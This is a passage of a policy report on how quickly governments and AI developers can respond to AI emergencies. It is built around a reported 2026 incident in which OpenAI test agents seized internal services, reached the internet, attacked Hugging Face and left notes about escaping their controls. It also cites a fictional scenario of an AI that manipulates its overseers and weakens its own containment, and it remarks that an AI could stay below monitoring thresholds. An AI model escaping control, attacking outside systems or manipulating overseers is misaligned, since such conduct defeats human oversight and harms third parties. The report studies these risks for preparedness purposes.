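| A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a hacking test | 27 June | 23 |
| A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal service | 5 July | 15 |
| Models reach the internet before the attack | 8 July | 12 |
| The attack on Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 9 |

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are the most damaging for OpenAI. On 27 June the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the models were on the internet. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

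It is less fair to judge OpenAI by the earlier rows of the table, because it has found no evidence connecting some of the May activity to the later attack. People familiar with its testing told Reuters that it often runs several tests at once, each producing far more data than staff can watch. A strange message from one agent in May would have looked like one oddity among many. But OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and by 5 July it knew that its models had taken over part of its network.

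This was a failure of escalation as well as detection. People saw nearly every sign in the table at or near the time, but the information stayed with those who treated each event as a technical fault to fix. Once they had fixed it, they had no reason to alert anyone more senior, let alone the government.

### When did the government find out?

Hugging Face announced on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. It didn't name an agency or say when it made the report. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries Reuters' reporting, adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch around 20 July about the breach. So the FBI probably learned of the attack between 13 and 16 July, and by 20 July at the latest. The attack was over or nearly over by the time it did.

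Reuters couldn't establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation after receiving the report, and the bureau declined to comment.

The White House may have learned that OpenAI was responsible only when the public did. On 23 July an official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). The Office of Representative Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* says the briefing was about OpenAI's disclosure. No public evidence shows that Kratsios knew earlier.

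OpenAI may not have told the government about the incident before it told the public. Casar asked whether the company had shared information about it with any government agency, and complained that its reply of 31 August named none. OpenAI may have told one without saying so, since it also left several of his other questions unanswered. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the company had no federal duty to report.

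Most of the official response since then has been an attempt to find out what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Official response |
|---|---|
| By 23 July | Kratsios receives a briefing |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 31 July | Members of the House Homeland Security Committee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 3 August | Senators of both parties write that the government "cannot be passive" |
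| 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 10 August | Casar and colleagues ask OpenAI to release its logs |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation and asks 16 questions |

Alabama's attorney general went further than most and subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. The request to preserve records was also useful, because investigators can't examine deleted records. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that the request covered the notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

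None of this affected the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI shut down the models, so there was no government decision delay to measure in July.

The government might have been able to help in the days between Hugging Face's report and OpenAI's discovery. On 19 July, agents were still gaining control of more of OpenAI's own systems. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in their evidence. If they already had the name when they contacted the FBI, one phone call to OpenAI could have brought the discovery forward by several days. This is a guess, because nobody has said when they found it. The call would also have required an investigator who recognized the name and knew whom to contact.

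The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, was short of leadership at the time. It lost its director in July after only three months. An earlier head had lasted four days in April, according to Khanna (2026). There is no evidence that the turnover slowed the response to the breach, but a center with a temporary head is less likely to volunteer for an unfamiliar job.

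Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that by September, the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models still had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

### What officials do in rehearsals

Researchers also use exercises because there are so few real incidents to study. RAND, an American research organization, runs a series called the Day After AGI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The players act as senior US officials at a meeting of the Principals Committee. In one scenario, they have to choose a response to a destructive cyberattack before they know whether a hostile state or an uncontrolled AI is behind it.

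The July breach raised the same problem on a smaller scale. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were. A government that blamed a foreign state might have threatened retaliation, but that would not have stopped the models, which were running in an American company's test environment. Taking time to identify the attacker can therefore be worthwhile, even while damage continues.

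In RAND's European exercises in 2026, participants also debated whether the incident was a crisis. The label often matters because it can determine who takes charge and which legal powers they may use, as it did when officials argued over whether Hurricane Katrina fell under the federal plan for catastrophes. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a crisis might shorten the debate. OpenAI's staff faced much the same question on 27 June, when they decided that the test could continue. They seem to have decided without much debate, and a longer discussion might have served them better.

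Exercises are a poor guide to how long a real response would take. The organizers decide how long each round lasts and when new facts arrive, so a decision reached in 40 minutes may only reflect the length of the round. Participants have also set aside the day and are already in the room. This removes most of detection and escalation, the two stages that went worst in July, as well as small practical problems, such as the hour or more that the White House spent trying to get Amodei on the phone.

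Unlike OpenAI's on-call staff, players in an exercise also know in advance that something serious is about to happen. They can't be sued or fired for shutting down a product that hundreds of millions of people use, so they may be bolder than real officials would be. RAND's exercises are more useful for finding the questions that groups get stuck on. If several groups of experienced people get stuck on whether they are in a crisis, real officials probably will too.

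### Would June's speed have helped in July?

The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* calls the OpenAI breach "qualitatively different" from the dispute over Fable 5, because the models improvised an attack on a real company. The difference that mattered for speed was whether outsiders could identify the problem. Fable 5 was on sale, so any customer with the right skills could look for faults and report them. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. Nobody outside the company could have tested it, and outsiders harmed by the attack couldn't tell where it came from.

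In June, the government ordered a shutdown about a day after learning of the danger. Suppose it could have acted as quickly in July. OpenAI connected its models to the attack 12 days after they reached the internet, so the order would have come on day 13, about a week after the attack had ended. An immediate order would have saved one day of the 13, or about 8 percent.

An earlier warning would have made far more difference. If OpenAI had warned the US government on 5 July, when it found its models had taken over an internal service, and the government had responded as quickly as it did in June, it would have acted on 6 July, two days before the models reached the internet. But officials would still have had to insist on stopping the tests while OpenAI's engineers were telling them the problem was fixed.

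## Which delays can be designed away before an AI emergency?

OpenAI and the government could have settled that argument before July 2026 by agreeing that whenever agents take over a computer outside their test, all similar tests stop until someone outside the testing team approves a restart. If OpenAI's staff had followed that rule on 5 July, they would not have resumed the hacking tests two days later, and the models would probably not have reached the internet on 8 July.

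An automatic trigger is a condition set in advance that starts an action without a new decision. Pre-delegation gives a lower-level official permission in advance to take a specified action under specified conditions, but the official must still decide whether to act. Contact lists and draft orders are more modest measures that leave the decision with the same people and shorten the work around it.

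### A flood barrier that closes by itself

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from storm surges with two floating gates that can close off the city's shipping channel from the North Sea. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, by the Dutch public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, the gates close automatically when the forecast water level rises above 3 meters near Rotterdam or 2.9 meters near Dordrecht, measured from roughly average sea level. Nobody has to approve the closure, although a Rijkswaterstaat team stands by to override the computer.

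The barrier dates from 1997, but a storm first caused an automatic closure at the normal threshold on 21 December 2023. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | The computer pages the operating team |
| About 03:00 | The team is in place, with the closure forecast for 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives an early warning |
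| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop ships, which gives it two hours |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates float out into the channel |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rest on the bottom |
| About 05:00 the next day | Ships can pass again |

The automatic decision saved the time officials might have spent debating whether the storm justified stopping ships bound for Europe's largest port. It did not make the gates move faster, and the process took more than 20 hours. Everyone also knew the rule, so the port had eight hours to prepare.

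Keeping an automatic system reliable takes a lot of work. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Bijl, 2006) reported that the Maeslant barrier did not meet its standard of at most one failed closure in 1,000, and that one in 100 was a realistic target after improvements. One in 100 was the legal limit by 2023, according to *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a review by the Dutch government's IT watchdog, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing. Staff test the barrier every month and close it once a year for practice. The watchdog also advised against replacing old control software without good reason, because it could trace none of about 2,100 incidents over twelve years to faults in that software.

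The standard for reopening the gates was even stricter, at one failure in 10,000. River water builds up behind them when they are closed, and by about 2 a.m. on the night of the storm it stood higher than the sea outside. An automatic action needs a reliable way to reverse it as well as a reliable way to start it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no agreed way to lift its order on Anthropic's models, and lifting it took 18 days.

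### How far should prices fall before trading stops?

American stock exchanges have automatic circuit breakers that pause trading to give people time to think. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. According to the legal news site JD Supra, a 7 percent fall after 3:25 p.m. does not stop trading, since the market is about to close.

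The 7 percent breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that the market-wide breaker had tripped only once before, on 27 October 1997.

Regulators had needed several attempts to find suitable thresholds. In 1997 the first threshold was a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, but share prices had risen so much that this was less than 5 percent. Regulators then switched to percentages, starting at 10. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 the Dow was down more than 9 percent at its lowest, too little to halt trading. The consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Regulators approved the present thresholds in 2012.

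The evidence from March 2020 is mostly favorable. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders did not rush to sell just before them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. In a model described by MIT Sloan, however, the mere existence of a breaker generally lowers share prices. WFE's members run the breakers, so they have an interest in finding that the breakers work. The sample is also small, with four halts in ten days of the same panic.

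The exchanges also reviewed the halts afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, asked for a study in September 2020, and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) came out the following March. Without such reviews, a bad threshold may stay in place until the next crisis exposes it.

A 15-minute halt is a small, reversible action at the start of the response that pauses the damage while people work out what is happening and decide what to do. That would suit many AI incidents. For example, a developer could cut a group of agents off from the internet as soon as they behaved strangely and reconnect them an hour later if nothing was wrong.

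### Permission to use nuclear weapons

President Eisenhower's advisers worried that a Soviet attack could kill the president, or cut him off from his forces, before he could order a response. In 1957 he approved a policy that allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, and by the end of 1959 they had detailed instructions. The permission applied only if an attack left no time to reach the president or his successor. In that situation, the policy removed the delays of escalation and authorization from one of the most dangerous decisions a government can make.

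In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The instructions that allowed this remained in force, but in 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the "always/never" problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Pre-delegation helps with "always", because an enemy can't prevent a launch by killing one person, but it makes "never" harder, because more people can start a war by mistake. Locks help with "never", but a commander who can't get the code can't carry out a genuine order.

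A switch for shutting down an AI system raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It has to work even if the system interferes with it, but a forged or mistaken order could disable a model that hospitals depend on. As with the orders to land planes and to shoot them down on September 11, how easy the switch should be to use depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A duty officer could reasonably have the power to pause one model for 24 hours, but not to disconnect a country's power grid.

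Bundy's warning also suggests that delegated powers should expire when a new president takes office, unless the new president renews them. Otherwise a president can inherit permissions he would never have given. A government that delegates should record how long approvals took before and after the delegation. The Pentagon has not published those times for its 2018 delegation of cyber operations.

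### What would count as an AI emergency?

The Dutch barrier responds to the height of the water, which anyone can measure. Officials have no comparable number for AI. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

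Researchers don't agree on what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that some definitions require an AI system to have escaped with no clear way of regaining control, while others include incidents that people could still reverse. They worry that officials without a usable definition will raise the alarm over minor incidents and miss the early signs of serious ones. They propose three levels: "deviation" causes harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained at a high cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

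Stix and colleagues separate the lower two levels by the amount of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. That makes sense for classifying incidents, but it would be a poor trigger because officials would have to wait for the damage. Gruetzemacher instead grades incidents by the response they deserve, from isolating a single data center to shutting down critical infrastructure. This helps keep the response in proportion, but a duty officer would still need a way to decide which grade applies.

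A better trigger would be an event that staff can observe before much harm occurs, such as a model's weights appearing on an outside machine, or a developer being unable to confirm within an hour that it can still shut a system down. Officials and companies could debate the list of triggers now, when a week's delay would do little harm.

An AI system might also learn where the threshold is and stay just below it, which a storm can't do. This is one reason Gruetzemacher recommends automatic breakers mainly for accidents. But simple breakers inside a company can still catch a system that isn't trying to hide, and OpenAI's monitoring did raise alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker should fail safe, so that the system disconnects by default if someone or something tampers with the breaker.

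### A name, a number and a draft

Most proposals for AI preparedness start with who should be in charge. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the lead agency for AI risks be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a dedicated emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate the departments and alert national security advisers.

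Naming a lead would shorten coordination only if other officials accepted the choice. CAISI has technical experts but no power to order a shutdown. In June 2026 the treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff led the discussions about Fable 5, and they would probably have done so even if a planning document had named someone else. It might work better to have CAISI establish the facts and to name a senior official, with a deputy, who has the authority to act on them.

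That official then has to reach the right people at any hour. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline with staff trained to recognize an AI emergency, partly because a worried employee at an AI company may not know whom to call. Government duty officers also need a contact at each major developer who can stop a model or a test, and one at each large cloud company who can cut off rented computers. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime already requires each member country to keep a contact available day and night for urgent requests.

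A contact list is easy to make, but it goes out of date quickly, and the person who answers may not have the authority to act. CNAS and Wasil et al. both recommend regular drills, which would reveal these problems. An unannounced call at 4 a.m. on a Sunday would probably reveal more than a scheduled exercise.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) also proposes requiring companies to report incidents to the government. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to explain in writing why it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovering it. This definition is better than one based on injuries because it covers near misses. The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would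 have missed the internal prototype behind the July attack, but Ortega notes that governments could extend the idea to internal models.

Officials can also draft orders in advance, leaving blanks for the name of the system and the evidence. CNAS suggests preparing contingency plans for particular AI risks so that the government can act faster. Finding practical problems while drafting an order may be more useful than having the text ready. If Commerce Department lawyers had gone through a foreign-access order with Anthropic's engineers in the spring of 2026, they would have learned that the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones.

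Some of these preparations save time only in combination. In the invented 60-hour timetable at the start, a faster legal check saved nothing on its own, and cutting coordination from 14 hours to 4 saved only 4 hours. If a named lead cut coordination to 4 hours and draft orders cut the legal check from 10 hours to 2, the response would be 10 hours faster.

### A review in 72 hours

Much of the argument over Fable 5's jailbreak in June was about evidence. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an independent agency, built on CAISI, that would handle such a case in four steps:

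1. The agency receives a credible report of an acute threat and starts a 72-hour review.
2. It decides whether the report is right and, if so, issues a temporary order that fits the danger.
3. Independent experts check the finding.
4. The agency publishes or files a written decision within 30 days. If it misses a deadline, the order lapses.

The order could be much milder than a shutdown. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer might only have to fix the fault and monitor the model. For something more serious, the agency could restrict who uses the model or require more detailed logs. Courts could review its decisions.

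Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would already have tested the model before its release and would only need to check one new claim against those results. In June, for example, it could have checked Anthropic's argument that other public models found the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Having earlier results to compare against would shorten the time needed to find out what is happening. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, so Rasser's plan would need a far bigger budget.

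Rasser's procedure would sometimes be slower. In June, its 72-hour review would have taken about two days longer than the government took. The delay seems worth accepting to get written evidence and perhaps a narrower order.

The same wait would have been more dangerous in July, because a review that began on 5 July would have ended on 8 July, the day the models reached the internet. Rasser puts the temporary order after the review. For internal tests, pausing first would be safer, and stopping a test for three days does the developer little harm and cuts off no customers.

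To keep companies from capturing the agency and politicians from controlling it, Rasser proposes fixed terms for its leaders, several competing outside evaluators and public findings. He points out that in June, a company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to an order against one of its competitors, with no published evidence. A new agency is very unlikely to be less transparent than that, but it could still become slow or timid.

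### Twelve capabilities out of thirteen

A government that has made some of these preparations may still lack an essential one. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot to find out which abilities different AI crises would require. They wrote 28 scenarios involving loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing a model that is already in use.

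For each combination of ability and scenario, the researchers asked whether the ability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, and judged that governments could not reliably improvise 12 of them. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 at once, while biological scenarios needed few.

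A response that needs 12 separate abilities fails if any one of them fails. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is only 28 percent. At 99 percent each, the chance rises to 89 percent.

The pilot can't show that real emergencies are like this. The researchers scored the abilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and some are things no government has ever tried. They also chose scenarios for variety and severity rather than likelihood, and the figure of 12 comes from the most demanding one. Their yes-or-no test for whether an ability is necessary probably exaggerates the problem, because a government with 11 of the 12 might still slow the damage. But the remaining 52 abilities could add to the number required. Mengesha and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative.

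The pilot's practical advice doesn't depend much on those numbers. Coordination ranked near the top under most of the strategies the researchers tried, so they recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking now which companies and foreign regulators would take part. Neither step costs much. The ranking changed when they counted only abilities that could decide the outcome alone. Containing a model already in use then came first and coordination fell close to the bottom, so coordination won't help much if the government can't stop the system.

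### AI on the crisis staff

AI systems could do a lot of a crisis team's routine work, such as sorting reports, translating messages, keeping a log, finding the relevant laws and filling in draft orders. In July, AI saved Hugging Face's investigators days of work.

Safety filters on commercial models initially delayed those investigators. Governments and developers could prevent this by agreeing before a crisis which investigators may use models with looser filters, and by testing that access. A crisis team also needs a second model from a different company, in case an order like the one in June shuts down the first.

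Speed is less of an advantage if the AI adviser can't be trusted. The system causing the emergency might be the same model that the crisis team uses, or it might have altered the logs that the team's model is reading. In a fictional scenario by Wasil and colleagues, an AI system wins the trust of a company's staff with useful scientific ideas, then helps its allies argue that the people calling for more safety shouldn't have power. It also suggests security improvements to its own containment that the scientists don't fully understand. The same thing could happen in a crisis team that had come to rely on one model's summaries.

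A team can reduce this risk by running a model from another developer on isolated government computers and keeping the original evidence next to every summary. People should check a sample of the summaries, and should read the key evidence themselves before ordering anything drastic. These steps don't guarantee independence, since models from different companies can learn the same mistakes from similar data. They also use up some of the time the AI saved. Sorting thousands of log entries is still a good job for an AI assistant, because people can check the results. Advice on whether to shut down a closely related model is much harder to check, and a crisis team should probably not ask the assistant for it.

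### Matching remedies to delays

| Delay | Remedy | Precedent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see a danger but treat it as a technical fault | Automatic trigger | Maeslant barrier | The threshold is wrong, or an AI system stays below it |
| Harm grows while people work out what is happening | Short automatic pause | Stock market circuit breakers | Nobody has agreed how to restart |
| Officials can't judge a new claim about a model | Standing baseline and 72-hour review | CAISI's evaluations | The dangerous model differs from the one tested |
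| Investigators have too much evidence to read | AI assistance | Hugging Face in July 2026 | Filters block the assistant, or the assistant is compromised |
| Nobody knows whom to call | Round-the-clock contacts | 2001 cybercrime convention | The list is out of date, or the contact can't act |
| Agencies dispute who is in charge | Named lead | 2016 directive on cyber incidents | The crisis doesn't fit the definition, or senior officials ignore the lead |
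| Lawyers start from a blank page | Draft orders | Hawaii's prepared correction message | The law or the technology has changed |
| The person who must approve is out of reach | Pre-delegation | Eisenhower's nuclear instructions | An official acts by mistake, or a new leader doesn't know about the permission |

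## Which delays would remain, and what would it cost to remove them?

Having a current contact list and a draft order doesn't shorten the time a duty officer needs to decide whether an alarm is real. An odd log entry could come from a dangerous AI system or a harmless bug, and it usually takes more observations to tell which.

### How much evidence is enough?

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to make this kind of decision with as little evidence as possible. His method, the sequential probability ratio test, has four steps:

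1. Officials choose two error rates. The first, α, is the chance of acting when there is no threat. The second, β, is the chance of dismissing a real one.
2. After each observation, they calculate how many times more likely the observations so far would be if the threat were real than if it weren't.
3. They act if that ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and stand down if it falls to β/(1 − α).
4. If the ratio is still between those values, they wait for another observation.

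When the threat is real, the average amount of evidence officials need is about (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) − β ln((1 − α)/β), where α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of missing a real threat. This follows from Wald's approximation, which *Sequential Hypothesis Test with Online Usage-Constrained Sensor Selection* (2016) sets out. If β is 10 percent, cutting α from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the average from 1.76 to 3.82, or about 2.2 times as much evidence.

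The number of observations officials need is the total evidence required divided by the average amount each observation provides. If they check a monitoring tool once an hour, that is also the number of hours they need. A weak tool might raise an alert 60 percent of the time when the threat is real and 40 percent of the time when it isn't. A better tool might do so 70 percent and 30 percent of the time.

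| False alarms that officials accept | Average wait with the weak tool | Average wait with the better tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 hours | 5 hours |
| 1% | 47 hours | 11 hours |
| 0.1% | 73 hours | 17 hours |

The real waits would be a little longer. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains that the approximation assumes the evidence lands exactly on a threshold, but the evidence usually goes past it.

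Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, according to *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022). A government therefore can't shorten the wait simply by moving its analysts to a new agency, and a bolder boss who decides sooner on the same evidence accepts more mistakes. Reorganization helps only if it brings in more evidence. For example, two agencies that pooled the results of two independent weak tools would halve their wait.

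A monitoring system that runs all year has a similar limit, because a threat could begin at any time. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when language models start making things up, gives the shortest possible average delay as roughly ln γ divided by the evidence in each observation. Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. With the better tool, the shortest average delay is about 19 hours if officials accept one false alarm a month, and 27 hours if they accept one a year. Eight extra hours is a fairly small delay to accept for making false alarms twelve times rarer, unless the threat spreads in a weekend.

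The mathematics holds only if officials know how often each kind of alert occurs with and without a threat. Nobody has those figures for an AI emergency, so real officials would need longer, or would make more mistakes than they expected. But some actions require less certainty than others. In the table's second column of waits, officials could pause a test after 5 hours, but wouldn't have enough evidence to cut off a hospital's software until hour 17.

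### Britain's lost month

Britain's response to the coronavirus in early 2020 included some delays that preparation could have removed and some that it probably couldn't. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025, Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, called February 2020 "a lost month" and summed up the response as "too little, too late".

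The evidence was poor partly because Britain had not built the means to collect it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that limited testing and weak surveillance hid the spread of the virus until about 13 March, when it became clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. Briefly's *UK Covid-19 pandemic surveillance was weeks out of date* reports that confirmed cases took up to three weeks to appear in the health database. *Chapter 4* of the government's technical report says that officials had to create some data sets during the pandemic.

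Bad data also made waiting look less harmful than it was. According to later testimony, the advice from SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, changed in mid-March because the epidemic was doubling every three days. But the blog julesandjames (2023) points out that SAGE's minutes for 16 March put the doubling time at five to six days. Infections grow about fivefold in a week if they double every three days, but only about two and a half times if they double every five to six.

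The government advised people to avoid contact on 16 March and announced a lockdown on 23 March, ten days after SAGE had realized how fast the virus was spreading. Missing evidence doesn't seem to be the main cause of that delay. None of the UK's four governments had planned for a lockdown. Hallett thought that earlier, milder restrictions would at least have given them time to see whether a lockdown was necessary, so an early measure can produce evidence as well as slow the damage.

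Reorganizing in the middle of the crisis didn't help much at first. In mid-March the government set up new ministerial groups, which it replaced in May. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that it was less clear how advice reached those groups (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

Hallett's most famous finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticized the executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" this. It also found, after checking with the modeller Neil Ferguson, that the scenario moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown. Moving the lockdown alone would therefore probably have prevented fewer deaths.

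The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive. But he replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, and the regulator had not questioned that finding. Two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, called the estimate speculative modelling presented as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Wood, Wit and colleagues argue more generally in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) that British statistics tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the response.

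We can be more confident that an earlier lockdown would have helped than about how much. When infections double every few days, any measure that works will prevent more of them if it starts a week earlier. But people may have begun to avoid one another before they were told to, and BBC News notes that the report doesn't say an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths over the whole pandemic. Hallett acknowledges that lockdowns also seriously harmed children, the economy and people with other illnesses. A government that locked down at every early warning would sometimes cause that harm in response to outbreaks that would have died out without a lockdown.

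### Waiting for companies

Some delays would remain because the government doesn't run the systems it may need to stop. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 breach was a prototype inside OpenAI, so officials could learn about it only after OpenAI's staff noticed the problem and decided to tell someone.

Congress could reduce this dependence by putting inspectors inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, or by requiring companies to send their security alerts to the government as they arise. It could even give officials their own switch. Each step would save time but add a risk. A live feed of a developer's alerts would attract spies, and a switch in a government office would attract hackers. Inspectors who spend years inside a company may also come to share its view of what counts as a minor fault.

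The need for the company's engineers would be harder to remove, because they know which machines run a model and what else will stop if they turn those machines off. In June 2026, only Anthropic's engineers could have built a way to cut off foreign users and no one else, and they would have needed to build it before the order arrived.

### Waiting for other governments

Governments sometimes wait for other countries when they don't need to. In March 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, didn't want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus, and thought it best to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The inquiry called this the wrong approach, according to BBC News. Britain needed nobody's permission to change its policy, so it could have avoided this delay without legal consequences.

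If a model runs on servers in another country and the host government won't act, the only options left are persuasion, sabotage and force, and attacking a data center there could start a war. The need for the host's consent is therefore very hard to remove, although governments can settle some of the argument in advance.

Some AI developers have safety policies under which they test models for dangerous capabilities before release and plan stronger safeguards for each higher level of danger. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that these policies fit closely with the prevention and warning phases of China's emergency framework. If Chinese and Western officials used similar levels, they could start a call by discussing whether a model had reached one, without first agreeing on what the levels should be. They would still have to trust each other's test results.

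### Waiting for physical work

Anthropic switched off two models in less than five hours, but a hospital that had built its records system around one of them might need weeks to replace it. The hospital could shorten that delay by paying for a second supplier and practicing the switch. Spending can also cut much of the time that other physical work takes, as long as someone buys the spare equipment and trains the staff years before they are needed.

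Some delays would remain however much a government spent. Britain began vaccinating people against the coronavirus in December 2020, before any other country, but still went into another lockdown in January because the vaccines needed time to reach enough people. For AI, the hardest limit is probably that a model's weights can be copied. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, officials can't retrieve every copy, however quickly they sign an order.

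### What does a second signature do?

Courts and legislatures add steps that a government could in principle remove by changing the law or the constitution. Veto player theory treats these steps mainly as obstacles to change. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) examines how extra approvals affect the number of mistakes.

In their model, an official approves a good proposal with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, p₂. If two officials must both agree, the chances of approval fall to p₁² and p₂². If either can approve alone, the chances rise to p₁(2 − p₁) and p₂(2 − p₂). The table uses invented figures, with each official approving 90 percent of justified emergency actions and 20 percent of mistaken ones.

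| Who has to approve | Justified actions that go ahead | Mistaken actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two officials | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two officials | 99% | 36% |
| Both members of either of two pairs | 96% | 8% |

Requiring a second official's signature blocks four-fifths of the mistaken actions that one official would have let through, but it also blocks a tenth of the justified ones. Both officials should have to agree if acting on the proposals they disagree about would do more harm than good on average.

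With these officials, if half of all proposed actions are justified, the second signature is worth having when a mistaken action does more than 56 percent as much harm as a justified one does good. If nine in ten are justified, the harm has to be about five times the good. A mistaken order to pause an internal test would rarely do that much harm, but a mistaken order to shut down a power grid easily could.

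The arrangement in the last row of the table does better than a single official on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a large enough organization could get arbitrarily close to perfect by combining these arrangements, even if everyone in it made mistakes, so long as their judgments were better than random. They say that cost prevents this. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) makes the same point about later research, in which mixed structures reduced errors but required consulting more people.

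Their basic model leaves out time, as they acknowledge. The two pairs in the table could work at the same time, so they needn't take much longer than one pair, but a government would have to keep four qualified people on call. The model also assumes that officials make mistakes independently, but four people who read the same misleading summary would decide little better than one.

Removing people from a decision doesn't guarantee speed either. In 2020 the UK government largely bypassed its Cabinet, and Hallett still found that it acted too late. The Welsh Cabinet was fully involved and usually decided by consensus. It received advice on 5 October that more restrictions were needed, and began a short lockdown on 23 October. In Scotland, a small group of ministers made the decisions and brought in strict local measures quickly that autumn. Three governments are too few to show whether smaller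 groups decide faster, but a small group can be slow if nobody in it wants to act.

### Checking an attack that wasn't there

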